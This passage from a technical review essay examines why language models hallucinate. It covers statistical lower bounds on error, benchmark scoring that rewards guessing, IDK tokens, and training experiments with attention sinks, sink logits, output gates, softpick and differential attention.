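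### A statistical minimum for errors

Kalai and colleagues explain such answers without mentioning attention heads. Their work extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), which describes a statistical cause "having nothing to do with the transformer LM architecture". They attribute the answers partly to pretraining and partly to how developers score models afterwards.

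The part about pretraining compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

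$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes a falsehood, err with subscript iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test items it misclassifies, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them. A model therefore writes falsehoods at least about twice as often as it misclassifies test items, as long as falsehoods far outnumber valid statements and δ is small.

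The model can misclassify an item in two ways, by placing a valid statement at or below the threshold or a falsehood above it. Twice the misclassification rate therefore equals the share of training text at or below the threshold plus the share of all falsehoods above it.

- Each falsehood above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|*E*|. The model therefore writes these falsehoods at least as often as their share of all falsehoods.
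- The share of training text at or below the threshold differs by at most δ from the model's own probability of writing something there. Valid statements can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that probability, and the rest is falsehood.

Adding the two gives the inequality.

For example, suppose a model has no information about anyone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each person. Every statement's probability falls just below the threshold, so the model rejects them all and misclassifies half the items. With δ at zero and 364 wrong dates for each right one, the inequality gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The true rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

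Training tends to make δ small for the same reason Nakkiran and colleagues give for calibration. If the model gave too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling down their probabilities would reduce the loss. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid every error, but it would imitate its training text badly and have a large δ. Calibration here means only how closely a model matches its training text at a single threshold. A model that declines when it is unsure can fail by that standard and still report accurate confidence in the answers it gives.

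A second theorem covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It uses an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of observations that have occurred exactly once is an estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, roughly 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be ones the model has never seen. Because the training text usually gives a date in such places, a model that matches it will give one too. With probability at least 99%,

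$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where sr is the share of facts that appear once, *N* is the number of training examples and |*E*| with subscript *c* is the number of wrong answers to question *c*. Kalai and colleagues summarise this as an error rate of at least 20% in the birthday example. That needs a lot of data. With δ at zero, the formula guarantees about 18% for a hundred million examples and under 8% for a million.

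### Scores that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to decline but often doesn't, and the other part of the explanation is how models are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for declining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect with two of the company's models. The one with slightly higher accuracy gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

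Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for answering, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds *t*. With a target of 75%, a mistake costs three points.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every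 penalty. Without the safeguard, all four models answered too often even when the rule was stated. They scored below zero when a wrong answer lost three or nine points, so they would have done better by declining every question.

This experiment shows which methods a scoring rule favours, but not whether accuracy scores caused the models' overconfidence. Testing that would require training models under different rules. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) comes closer to such a test by training models to follow stated confidence targets, and reports that this is feasible across diverse benchmarks and model sizes.

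One objection to this explanation, raised in *Innovation* (2026), is that the 2024 framework has no standard of truth beyond the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating if it writes a true sentence that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text has no errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the mistakes in real text should only make models hallucinate more.

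*Paper close reading*, a 2026 LessWrong commentary on the paper's abstract and introduction, asks why leading models hallucinate less as their benchmark scores rise, if those benchmarks reward guessing. When its author repeated the birthday question, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both declined to answer. DeepSeek's current model again invented dates, but declined once the prompt offered that option. Developers can evidently train for more than accuracy and resist whatever pressure the benchmarks create. The commentary also suggests that models may confabulate because human graders and reward models can rate plausible falsehoods as true, and so reward them during training. This would happen even if nobody cared about benchmarks.

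The inequality's most important limitation for the conjecture about silent heads is that it gives only a minimum, and architecture can add errors above it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model must choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time on average. Forced head output could conceivably do similar damage by blurring information that the model has. But no change to the heads can supply a birthday that was never in the training text, and a model with perfectly silent heads would still have learned from that text to give a date.

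### A token for not knowing

Some researchers have added abstention to the output directly. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, gave existing models an extra vocabulary entry, the IDK token, and continued their training on ordinary text. Normally the training target puts all the probability on the token that actually comes next. Cohen and colleagues move a share λ of it to the IDK token:

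$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{P(\text{correct token})}{\max_i P(i)}\right)$$

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1 and its most likely token 0.4, λ is 0.375, so the target becomes 62.5% on the correct token and 37.5% on IDK. If the most likely token is correct, λ is zero, and an extra term in the loss penalises any probability on IDK. The factor of one half keeps IDK's share of the target from exceeding the correct token's. Without the extra term and the factor of one half, models learned to predict IDK almost everywhere.

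They trained Mistral 7B in this way on a billion tokens and tested it on completing factual sentences. The following percentages of all questions come from their precision and recall figures.

| Test | Right before | Wrong before | Right after | Wrong after | IDK after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 19.7 | 28.3 |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2 | 28.8 | 65.5 | 8.5 | 26.0 |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8 | 54.2 | 44.3 | 17.2 | 38.5 |
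| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1 | 51.9 | 40.6 | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| PopQA | 35.5 | 64.5 | 20.5 | 5.7 | 73.8 |

Wrong answers fell by more than half on every test. The loss of right answers ranged from none on TriviaQA to over two-fifths on PopQA. Summarisation scores dropped slightly. In the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, training became unstable and the share of right answers collapsed.

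Much of this gain was available without a new token, because the original model's softmax output already contained most of the information needed to decline. Cohen and colleagues also sampled several answers from the original Mistral and declined to answer unless more than half agreed in meaning. This method got 52.5% of TriviaQA questions right and 24.1% wrong, and 20.4% of PopQA questions right and 9.3% wrong. The IDK token reduced wrong answers by only about four percentage points more than sampling did, though it needs one answer instead of several.

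The IDK token also does not fully separate the birthday question from "name any date". The value of λ depends on how much less probable the correct token is than the model's top choice, whatever the reason. An exactly flat distribution gives a λ of zero in both cases, and an uneven one can train the model to predict IDK in both. Ordinary text often allows many continuations, and Cohen and colleagues had to ignore the IDK token when testing longer passages because the model was so likely to produce it. They suggest restricting the training to words that state facts, such as names.

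Kanber tried a similar token with different training examples, scrambling some inputs and making ABSTAIN the correct response to them. In a tiny network that had to learn pairs of tokens, confident wrong answers on unseen inputs fell from 95% to zero, but accuracy on pairs seen once fell from 100% to 55%. The scrambling randomly changed inputs to other tokens, so it probably taught the network to abstain on some of the supposedly unseen inputs.

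With the best setting, a small question-answering model abstained on 89% of nonsense questions, and its accuracy on real ones fell from 57.8% to 55.0%. But it abstained on only 3.2% of the real questions and still got more than 40% of them wrong. It had learned to recognise gibberish, which is easier than recognising a sensible question whose answer it doesn't know. Kanber added the token and the training examples together, so the results can't show that the missing token was the problem. The same examples with the word "unknown" as the answer might have worked just as well.

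An IDK token superficially resembles Miller's phantom key, since both are extra entries in a softmax that take probability or weight away from the others. But weight on the phantom key adds nothing to the residual stream, whereas the model can predict IDK only if its heads and feed-forward layers write something into the final state that raises the token's score. Cohen and colleagues also changed the training target to teach their models when to use the token, while a head with a phantom key can learn from ordinary text prediction, which doesn't label answers the model should have withheld. A drop in wrong answers after adding an IDK token is therefore not evidence that silent heads help a model say it does not know.

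## Training experiments with gates and sink logits

Several research groups have trained models that differ only in whether their heads have a built-in way to contribute nothing. The groups compared these models mainly on text prediction and standard benchmarks, so the results are much more relevant to the first two links of the conjecture than to the last two.

### Silencing a head and filtering what it reads

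The sink logit extends Miller's off-by-one repair. Each head learns one number, *b*, as the score of the phantom key:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that this amounts to running ordinary softmax and then scaling down the result:

$$y_i = \sigma(\ell_i - b) \sum_{j \le i} \mathrm{softmax}(s_i)_j \, v_j, \qquad \ell_i = \ln \sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})$$

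The sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ℓ measures the overall level of the scores. For three irrelevant keys that each score −2, ℓ is −0.90. When *b* is zero, the multiplier is 0.29, which is also the total weight that off-by-one softmax gives the real positions. An ordinary attention sink with a value of zero also multiplies the rest of the head's output, in its case by one minus the sink's weight.

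An output gate computes the multiplier from the current position's state, *x*, instead of from the scores:

$$y_i' = \sigma(w \cdot x_i)\, y_i$$

The head learns the vector *w*. Unlike a sink logit, an output gate can suppress a head's output even when some key matches well. Some versions use a separate multiplier for each number in *y*.

A value gate acts earlier, on each value vector before the head averages them:

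$$y_i' = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, g_j\, v_j, \qquad g_j = \sigma(w \cdot v_j + c)$$

If a head splits its attention equally between a useful value with a gate of 0.9 and an irrelevant one with a gate of 0.1, their weights in the output are 0.45 and 0.05. The useful value then has nine times the weight of the irrelevant one, and the total weight falls from 1 to 0.5. Wang calls this noise filtering. Value gates can also bring a head's output close to zero, but only if the gates are near zero at all the positions the head attends to. Each gate is the same for every later word that attends to its position, because it depends only on the value there.

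In a small artificial task, Wang gave each item a random key, so a head could not distinguish relevant items from irrelevant ones before reading them. Off-by-one softmax did not help. A value gate came close to the accuracy of a model trained with the irrelevant values set to zero. When the keys did reveal the content, the head attended to the relevant items, which left nothing for a filter to remove.

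### Training with off-by-one softmax

Kaul et al. trained two small models based on OpenAI's GPT-2, identical except that one used off-by-one softmax. In that model, the first token received 4% of attention, compared with 46% in the other. Counting every head at every position, the first token received the most attention in 2% of cases, compared with 53%. Training was just as stable, and the models predicted text about equally well.

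The paper's abstract reports a larger fall in the share of attention, from 65% to 3.3%, but according to the results table, those figures are how often the first token received the most attention. They also come from 1.4-billion-parameter models that differed in both their softmax and their optimiser (the procedure that updates a model's parameters during training). The 46% and 4% figures therefore better measure the effect of off-by-one softmax alone.

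Kaul et al. also let every token attend to all of the first ten tokens, even those that came after it in the text. One of the ten still became a sink, but not always the same one. This fits the explanation that sinks form at positions every token can attend to.

Miller's off-by-one softmax only partly achieved its original purpose. It reduced massive activations, the extremely large numbers that make models hard to compress, at the first token but hardly at all elsewhere. Eliminating them also required the new optimiser. With both changes, storing the 1.4-billion-parameter model's weights in four bits barely affected its predictions, whereas the ordinary model became unusable at that precision.

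### Separating the two benefits

Wang's study, dated September 2026, separates the benefit of silence from the benefit of filtering. It compares models with 10, 50, 124 and 350 million parameters, trained on educational web text. At each size, Wang trained the main designs three times with different random seeds. Models with the same seed started from the same parameters wherever their designs allowed and were trained on the same text in the same order.

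The outcome is the loss in nats, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A reduction of 0.01 nats means the geometric mean of this probability rose by about 1%. The table below shows how much adding a sink logit to an ordinary model reduced its loss, and how much further the loss fell when a value gate was added too. The norm gate closes on short value vectors, while the projection gate learns which directions to block, as in the formula above.

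| Parameters | Sink logit | Adding a norm gate | Adding a projection gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10M | 0.0185 ± 0.0033 | −0.0008 ± 0.0013 | 0.0036 ± 0.0008 |
| 50M | 0.0068 ± 0.0003 | 0.0030 ± 0.0009 | 0.0065 ± 0.0016 |
| 124M | 0.0052 ± 0.0025 | 0.0036 ± 0.0006 | 0.0054 ± 0.0012 |
| 350M | 0.0103 ± 0.0084 | 0.0084 ± 0.0039 | 0.0089 ± 0.0027 |

In the smallest models, nearly all the benefit came from letting heads contribute nothing. By 124 million parameters, filtering with a projection gate contributed about as much. The sink logit result at 350 million parameters is too noisy to show whether the trend continues. The three seeds gave reductions of 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026, so a single run accounts for most of the average.

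Meanwhile, the phantom key's share of all attention rose from 12% at 10M parameters to 54% at 350M. Wang suggests that larger ordinary models get better at using sinks to approximate a head that contributes nothing, so a built-in mechanism helps them less even though they use it more. The trained models are consistent with this. From 124M to 350M, the ordinary model's attention to its first position rose from 6% to 11%, and the value there shrank from 0.42 to 0.36 of the typical length. With a sink logit, both sizes gave the first position under 1% of their attention and left its value at a normal length.

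Heads seem to benefit more when the spare attention contributes nothing. Wang also tried adding a learned token at the start of the text, which heads could use as a sink, but this token had a learned value. At 10M it reduced the loss by only 0.0025 ± 0.0041, compared with 0.0185 for the sink logit. In another variant, gates moved attention away from short value vectors but kept the weights summing to one. Training left these gates almost fully open, and they gave no measurable benefit at any of the three sizes tested.

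Silence and filtering overlap more than the table suggests. A value gate reduces the total weight as well as changing the proportions, and Wang counts both effects as filtering, so some of the benefit credited to filtering could come from heads being closer to silent. The gates closed furthest on newlines, punctuation and words like "the" and "and", and token identity explained 77% to 81% of the variation in how far they closed.

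### Adding noise to the values

Wang deliberately added noise to value vectors, which is the closest test of the conjecture's second link, that forced output puts noise into the residual stream. For each head in each text, Wang selected the quarter of positions with the shortest value vectors. Wang then added to each of these values a vector pointing in the direction of a real value from another position, usually in an unrelated text. At a dose of 0.4, the added vector's length was 40% of the head's median value length. Wang used models that had already finished training and changed nothing else.

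| 124M model | Attention on corrupted positions | Rise in loss, dose 0.4 | Rise in loss, dose 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36% | 0.110 | 2.63 |
| Sink logit | 20% | 0.021 | 0.13 |
| Norm gate | 44% | 0.042 | 4.40 |
| Projection gate | 22% | 0.029 | 0.26 |
| Sink logit and projection gate | 19% | 0.020 | 0.18 |

At a dose of 0.4, the ordinary model's loss rose five times as much as the sink-logit model's. A sink logit cannot remove corruption from a value, so Wang attributes the difference to how much corrupted material each model took in. The model with a norm gate attended to the corrupted positions even more than the ordinary model did, but the gate suppressed much of what came from them. At a dose of 0.8, the added vectors were long enough to open the gate, and the gate hurt more than it helped. The 350M models gave a similar result for the sink logit. At a dose of 0.4, their loss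 rose by 0.015 nats with the sink logit and 0.119 nats without it.

When Wang corrupted half the positions in the ordinary 124M model at a dose of 0.4, vectors taken from real values raised the loss by 0.48 nats, while random vectors of the same length raised it by only 0.03. Meaningless numbers seem to disrupt later layers much less than information that looks real but belongs to another text. A head that has to attend to something irrelevant would add the more harmful kind of noise.

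The experiment supports part of the second link, that models whose heads have a direct way to contribute nothing are less exposed to irrelevant content. But it doesn't measure how much noise an ordinary model's heads produce without interference. It also probably favours the sink logit. An ordinary model uses positions with short value vectors to keep its heads' outputs small, and Wang corrupted those positions, probably often including the first. The sink logit acts as a phantom key, which has no value to corrupt. The test also included only one trained model of each design.

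The reduction in loss that a sink logit gives on clean text is a better measure of how much forced output harms a model in ordinary use. At 124M, that reduction was 0.005 nats, about a twentieth of the damage from a dose of 0.4. Either forced output does little harm to text prediction at this size, or ordinary heads already avoid most of it.

The rise in loss also does not test the third link, because Wang reports only the total loss, not whether the noise made the models less certain or confidently wrong.

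### Output gates in larger models

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested gates at a much larger scale in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. Their main comparison used models trained on 400 billion tokens, each with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for any one token. They measured text prediction by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

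| Change to attention | Perplexity | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Output gate, a multiplier for each number | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| Output gate, one multiplier per head | 5.792 | 7.3% |
| Output gate shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% |
| Gate on the values | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| Output gate that ignores the text | 5.917 | 36.4% |
| Output gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% |

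The best gate reduced perplexity by about 4% and raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 58.8% to 60.8%. Extra parameters don't explain this, since adding 50% more heads added as many parameters but gave a perplexity of 5.953. A version with one multiplier per head came close to the best result with under two million added parameters. The benefit was smaller in dense models, where every parameter is active for every token. In a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity fell from 6.18 to 6.13.

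The sink nearly disappeared only when each head had its own gate and the gate depended on the current token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found the same in models with 7 billion parameters. In the ordinary model, 46% of heads gave the first token a large amount of attention. A gate computed from the current state reduced this share to between 4% and 6% if each head had at least one gate of its own, but only to 31% if all heads shared one. Gates that depended only on the position, or on nothing, left it above 40%.

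Sun and colleagues conclude that a model learns to use sinks as a substitute for a gate and stops using them once it has a real one. But perplexity hardly changed, going from 10.1 to between 10.0 and 10.2. A model can therefore lose nearly all its sinks without predicting text noticeably better, which suggests that the sinks were already an adequate substitute.

A model with a gate also won't necessarily learn to close it. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, added output gates to models with about a million parameters and trained them briefly. First-token attention was 26% with gates and 32% without, but the three runs without gates ranged from 9% to 46%, so they call the comparison inconclusive. Their gates averaged 0.69, against 0.12 for the best gate in Qiu and colleagues' models, so most heads were still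 contributing output at most positions.

In a separate comparison, Rizwan and colleagues trained the ordinary model only on the answer at the end of each sequence, instead of on every token. Attention to the first token fell to 5%, while accuracy at finding the answer stayed about the same. Sinks apparently form because the model is trained to make predictions at many positions where some heads have nothing useful to attend to.

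### Long texts

Output gates helped most when Qiu and colleagues extended models to texts longer than those used in training. They first trained the 1.7-billion-parameter models to handle 32,000 tokens. At that length, the gated and ordinary versions scored almost the same on RULER, a set of tasks that require finding and using information in a long input. The researchers then extended both versions to 128,000 tokens by adjusting how the models encode position, without further training.

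| Input length after extension | Ordinary | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 32,000 tokens | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000 tokens | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 tokens | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Qiu and colleagues suggest that ordinary models depend on sinks to regulate their attention, and that the sinks do not adapt when the position encoding changes. The near-tie before the extension supports this, because it means the sinks did little harm under the models' training conditions.

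Of all the training results, these scores are the closest to a test of contextual hallucination, because a model that fails to find a clause in a long contract may invent one. But RULER measures only whether the model retrieves the right information. When retrieval fails, it doesn't distinguish between inventing an answer and admitting failure.

### Exact silence can go too far

Sink logits and sigmoid gates can bring a head's output close to zero but never exactly there. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, replace softmax with a function that can reach zero:

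$$a_{ij} = \frac{\max(\exp(s_{ij}) - 1,\, 0)}{\sum_{k \le i} \left|\exp(s_{ik}) - 1\right|}$$

Any position with a score of zero or less gets no weight, so the three irrelevant keys that score −2 produce an output of exactly zero. They still count in the denominator, which lets training adjust their scores.

Softpick eliminated sinks at both sizes that Zuhri and colleagues trained in full. The model with 340 million parameters performed about as well as one with softmax, but the model with 1.8 billion was clearly worse than its softmax equivalent. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage was 43.5%, compared with 49.4% for softmax, and its final training loss was 0.12 nats higher. That difference in loss is far larger than any benefit Wang measured from a sink logit.

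One possible reason is that some heads were dead, which Zuhri and colleagues defined as having an output of practically zero for at least 95% of tokens. In the larger model, 43% of heads were dead early in training and 21% at the end. In the smaller model, 9% were dead at the end.

With softpick, irrelevant positions also reduce the weight of the relevant one. Suppose one key scores 2 and a thousand others score −2. Softpick gives the matching key a weight of 0.7%, whereas softmax gives it 5%. Softpick gives the other keys no weight, so the head reads only the matching key's value, but at very low strength. The softpick models were no better at retrieving a hidden passkey from long texts, although their attention was much more selective.

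Fu and colleagues found a related problem with more conventional designs. In models of 0.6 to 2 billion parameters, a few heads contributed most of the output while many contributed almost nothing. Adding a training penalty for uneven use raised average benchmark accuracy in all nine combinations of size and attention design, for example from 45.5% to 46.8% in the largest model with ordinary attention. So more inactivity is not always better, and a head may be inactive because it was undertrained rather than because the text contains nothing relevant to it.

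### Disagreement over why gates help

If gates improve models by letting heads contribute nothing, that is evidence that forced output is harmful. But Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to nonlinearity. In ordinary attention, the matrix that produces the values and the matrix that converts the head's output are both linear, so together they are equivalent to a single matrix of limited rank. A gate between them adds a nonlinear step, which lets the head compute more complicated functions. Qiu and colleagues also credit sparsity, meaning that most gates are nearly closed at any moment.

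Two variants tested by Qiu and colleagues help separate these explanations. One used a gate that could not go below 0.5, so it could at most halve a head's output and gave the head no direct way to be silent. It still achieved nearly half of the best gate's reduction in perplexity. The other had no gate and instead rescaled each head's output to a standard length. This should make silence harder, because it enlarges outputs that are nearly zero. Yet perplexity fell to 5.847, a reduction about two-thirds as large as the best gate's. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have little to do with silence, although silence may account for the rest.

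Wang interprets the nonlinearity as filtering, and argues that studies disagree partly because the balance between filtering and silence changes with model size. Fu and colleagues offer another explanation. When the first token serves as a sink, queries have to stay close to its key and other keys have to stay away from it, which leaves less room to distinguish between relevant tokens. A sink logit or gate removes that restriction.

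In Fu and colleagues' comparison, sink logits and gates both raised average benchmark accuracy by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. The effect on text prediction was less consistent, as the gated model was slightly worse than the ordinary one at 0.6 billion parameters but slightly better at 1 and 2 billion. Differences this small are hard to interpret when the results of Wang's three 350M runs varied so much.

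### What the experiments measured

| Study | Size of matched models | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Kaul et al. | 60M to 1.4B | Perplexity, attention on the first token, massive activations, effects of compression |
| Wang | 10M to 350M | Loss, attention on sinks and the phantom key, effects of added noise, word and sentence completion |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1.7B and 15B | Perplexity, training stability, benchmark accuracy, use of long texts |
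| Sun and colleagues | 7B | Perplexity, sinks, massive activations |
| Zuhri and colleagues | 340M and 1.8B | Loss, benchmark accuracy, passkey retrieval, sinks, effects of compression |
| Fu and colleagues | 0.6B to 2B | Text prediction, benchmark accuracy, how evenly models use their heads |
| Rizwan and colleagues | About 1M | Attention on the first token, retrieval of a planted fact |

None of these measurements is a calibration error, a hallucination rate on questions answered from memory, or a measure of how often a model declines to answer. A brief search found no other studies that report any of the three for models differing only in a gate or sink logit. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have sink logits and published hallucination figures, but they also differ from other companies' models in data and training.

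The benchmark results are weak evidence that gates help a model say it does not know. The output gate's two-point gain on MMLU means fewer wrong answers, but MMLU gives no credit for declining to answer, and the gain could reflect more knowledge. Designers have nevertheless begun to cite honesty as a reason for using gates. *ZetaGPT* (2026), which describes a reference implementation of a language model, adopts Qiu and colleagues' gate partly because earlier studies associate sinks with hallucination. That association could exist even if the gate does not reduce hallucination.

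### What lower loss implies about calibration

Loss does depend partly on calibration. Suppose a model gives a confidence *c* that each of its answers is right, and let *r*(*c*) be the share of answers with that confidence that are right. The average loss on predicting whether an answer is right is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(r(c)\,\|\,c)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[H(r(c))\big]$$

The first term measures miscalibration. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the confidence equals the share of right answers. The second term is the uncertainty that remains after correcting the confidence, and it falls when a model better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. A lower loss can come from either term.

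For example, a model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with a loss of 0.61 nats. A second model is also right 70% of the time overall. On half the questions it reports 95% confidence and is right 90% of the time, and on the other half it reports 60% confidence and is right 50% of the time. Its loss is lower, at 0.53 nats, even though it is overconfident on both halves and has an ECE of 0.075.

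The losses in the training experiments are even less informative, because they average over every token in ordinary text, and few of those tokens are part of an obscure fact. If one token in 200 were, an average reduction of 0.005 nats could come entirely from a 1-nat reduction on those tokens, or from slightly better prediction of punctuation with no change on facts. Small differences in loss therefore neither support an effect on honesty nor rule one out.

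A gate may also have little miscalibration to remove at this stage, since nearly all the pretrained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, even the smallest, were already well calibrated on short answers. A fair comparison would give a gated model and an ordinary one the same later training, which often harms calibration, and then test both on questions they can and cannot answer. A pair like Qiu and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models should be large enough.

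## Differential attention and its hallucination tests

*Differential Transformer* (2024) uses matched models to test whether a change to attention heads reduces hallucination. Its heads subtract one set of attention weights from another, and the paper reports fewer hallucinations in summaries and in answers about documents. The subtraction is meant to keep a head from attending to irrelevant text while it attends to relevant text. Whether it also lets the head contribute nothing depends on how the model processes the result, which differs between the original design and its 2026 successor.

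### Subtracting one set of weights from another

A differential head computes two queries and two keys at each position, but only one value. Each pair of query and key goes through its own softmax, which gives two complete sets of weights, *a* and *b*. The head multiplies the second set by a factor λ, subtracts it from the first and uses the result to combine the values:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} (a_{ij} - \lambda\, b_{ij})\, v_j$$

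If both sets of attention weights are high at the same irrelevant position, the subtraction removes much of that weight, while a position with a high weight only in the first set keeps most of it. Noise-cancelling headphones work on a similar principle.

The model learns λ through four vectors, *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, in each layer:

$$\lambda = \exp(p \cdot q) - \exp(r \cdot s) + \lambda_{\text{init}}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{init}} = 0.8 - 0.6\, e^{-0.3(l-1)}$$

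Here *l* is the layer number, so λ starts training at 0.2 in the first layer and at close to 0.8 in the deepest ones. All heads in a layer share one λ, which is the same for every token.

Suppose the two sets of weights over three positions are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and λ is 0.8. The differences are (0.34, −0.02, −0.12). The head now mostly reads the first position and subtracts a little of the values at the other two, which an ordinary head cannot do. The new weights add up to 0.2. Since *a* and *b* each sum to one, the differences always sum to 1 − λ:

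$$\sum_{j \le i} (a_{ij} - \lambda\, b_{ij}) = 1 - \lambda$$

The cancellation can also be exact. If the two attention maps are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.25, 0.375, 0.375), subtracting 0.8 times the second from the first gives (0.2, 0, 0), so the head attends only to the first position.

### Normalisation restores the size of a small output

A total weight of 0.2 looks like a step towards silence, but the original design undoes it. Before the final matrix, the model divides each head's output by its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared entry, and multiplies it by a constant:

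$$\hat y_i = (1 - \lambda_{\text{init}})\, \frac{y_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(y_i)}$$

Dividing an output by its RMS preserves only its direction, so shrinking the output to a hundredth of its size doesn't change the result.

Suppose none of three positions is relevant to a head, and both sets of weights are one third on each. With λ at 0.8, the differences are 0.067 each, and the output is a fifth of what an ordinary head would produce. Normalisation makes this output as long as that of the head that read only the first position, so a head that finds nothing relevant no longer has a smaller output.

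The effect is stronger in longer texts. In *Differential Transformer V2* (2026), Ye, Dong and colleagues, who also designed the first version, consider a head that spreads its attention evenly over *n* unrelated values of standard size. The values largely cancel, leaving an output with an RMS of 1/√*n*. An ordinary head's output would stay fairly small, but the first version's normalisation multiplies it by √*n*, or about 90 for a text of 8,192 tokens. Ye and colleagues found that this made large training runs unstable.

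A head in the first version could still add little to the residual stream if its output pointed in a direction that the final matrix shrinks, but it would have to learn to do this, much as an ordinary head has to learn to use a sink. The first version cancels noise, but it gives heads no direct way to contribute nothing and in one respect makes doing so harder.

*Differential Transformer* reports a loss of 3.062 nats for a differential model with 1.4 billion parameters, compared with 3.087 for an ordinary model of the same size. Removing the normalisation from the differential model made training unstable and raised the loss to 3.122. Adding the same step to an ordinary model changed almost nothing, so the improvement seems to come from the subtraction.

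### Six tests with documents

The hallucination tests compared two models of about 2.8 billion parameters, one ordinary and one differential, trained in the same way on 350 billion tokens. Each model summarised documents from three collections and answered questions about documents from three others, with 100 examples from each collection. OpenAI's GPT-4o received each output with a reference answer and judged whether the output was accurate and free of hallucinations. Each score is the share of outputs that passed.

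| Collection | Task | Ordinary | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Summary | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| CNN/DM | Summary | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| MultiNews | Summary | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Qasper | Questions on one document | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| HotpotQA | Questions on several documents | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Questions on several documents | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The differential model did better on all six datasets, but most of the gaps are small for samples of this size. If we treat the two models' results as independent, the standard error of each gap is about 7 points, and only the 19-point gap on MultiNews is more than twice that. The combined results are much stronger evidence. The ordinary model passed 211 of 600 examples (35%) and the differential model passed 276 (46%), a gap of nearly four standard errors.

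Those calculations cover only the variation that comes from the choice of examples. Because they use one trained model of each design, they cannot show how much the result would vary between training runs, and that variation mattered a good deal in Wang's experiments with sink logits. The use of GPT-4o as the judge is a lesser concern, because *Differential Transformer* reports that earlier studies found its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human annotators.

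All six tests measure contextual hallucination, since the documents contained the facts the model needed. They don't test confabulation, where the model has to answer from memory. They also don't test answer-level abstention, because declining was never the right response.

### Fewer hallucinations or better retrieval

Improving retrieval should reduce contextual hallucinations, even if the model is just as likely to invent an answer when retrieval fails. In one retrieval test, texts of about 4,000 tokens contained six sentences that each assigned a number to a city, and the model had to give the numbers for two of the cities. The ordinary model's accuracy was 55% and the differential model's was 85%. In a similar test where the answer came at the end of the text, the share of attention on the answer was 9% in the ordinary model and 40% in the differential model, while the share on irrelevant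 text was 49% in the ordinary model and 1% in the differential model.

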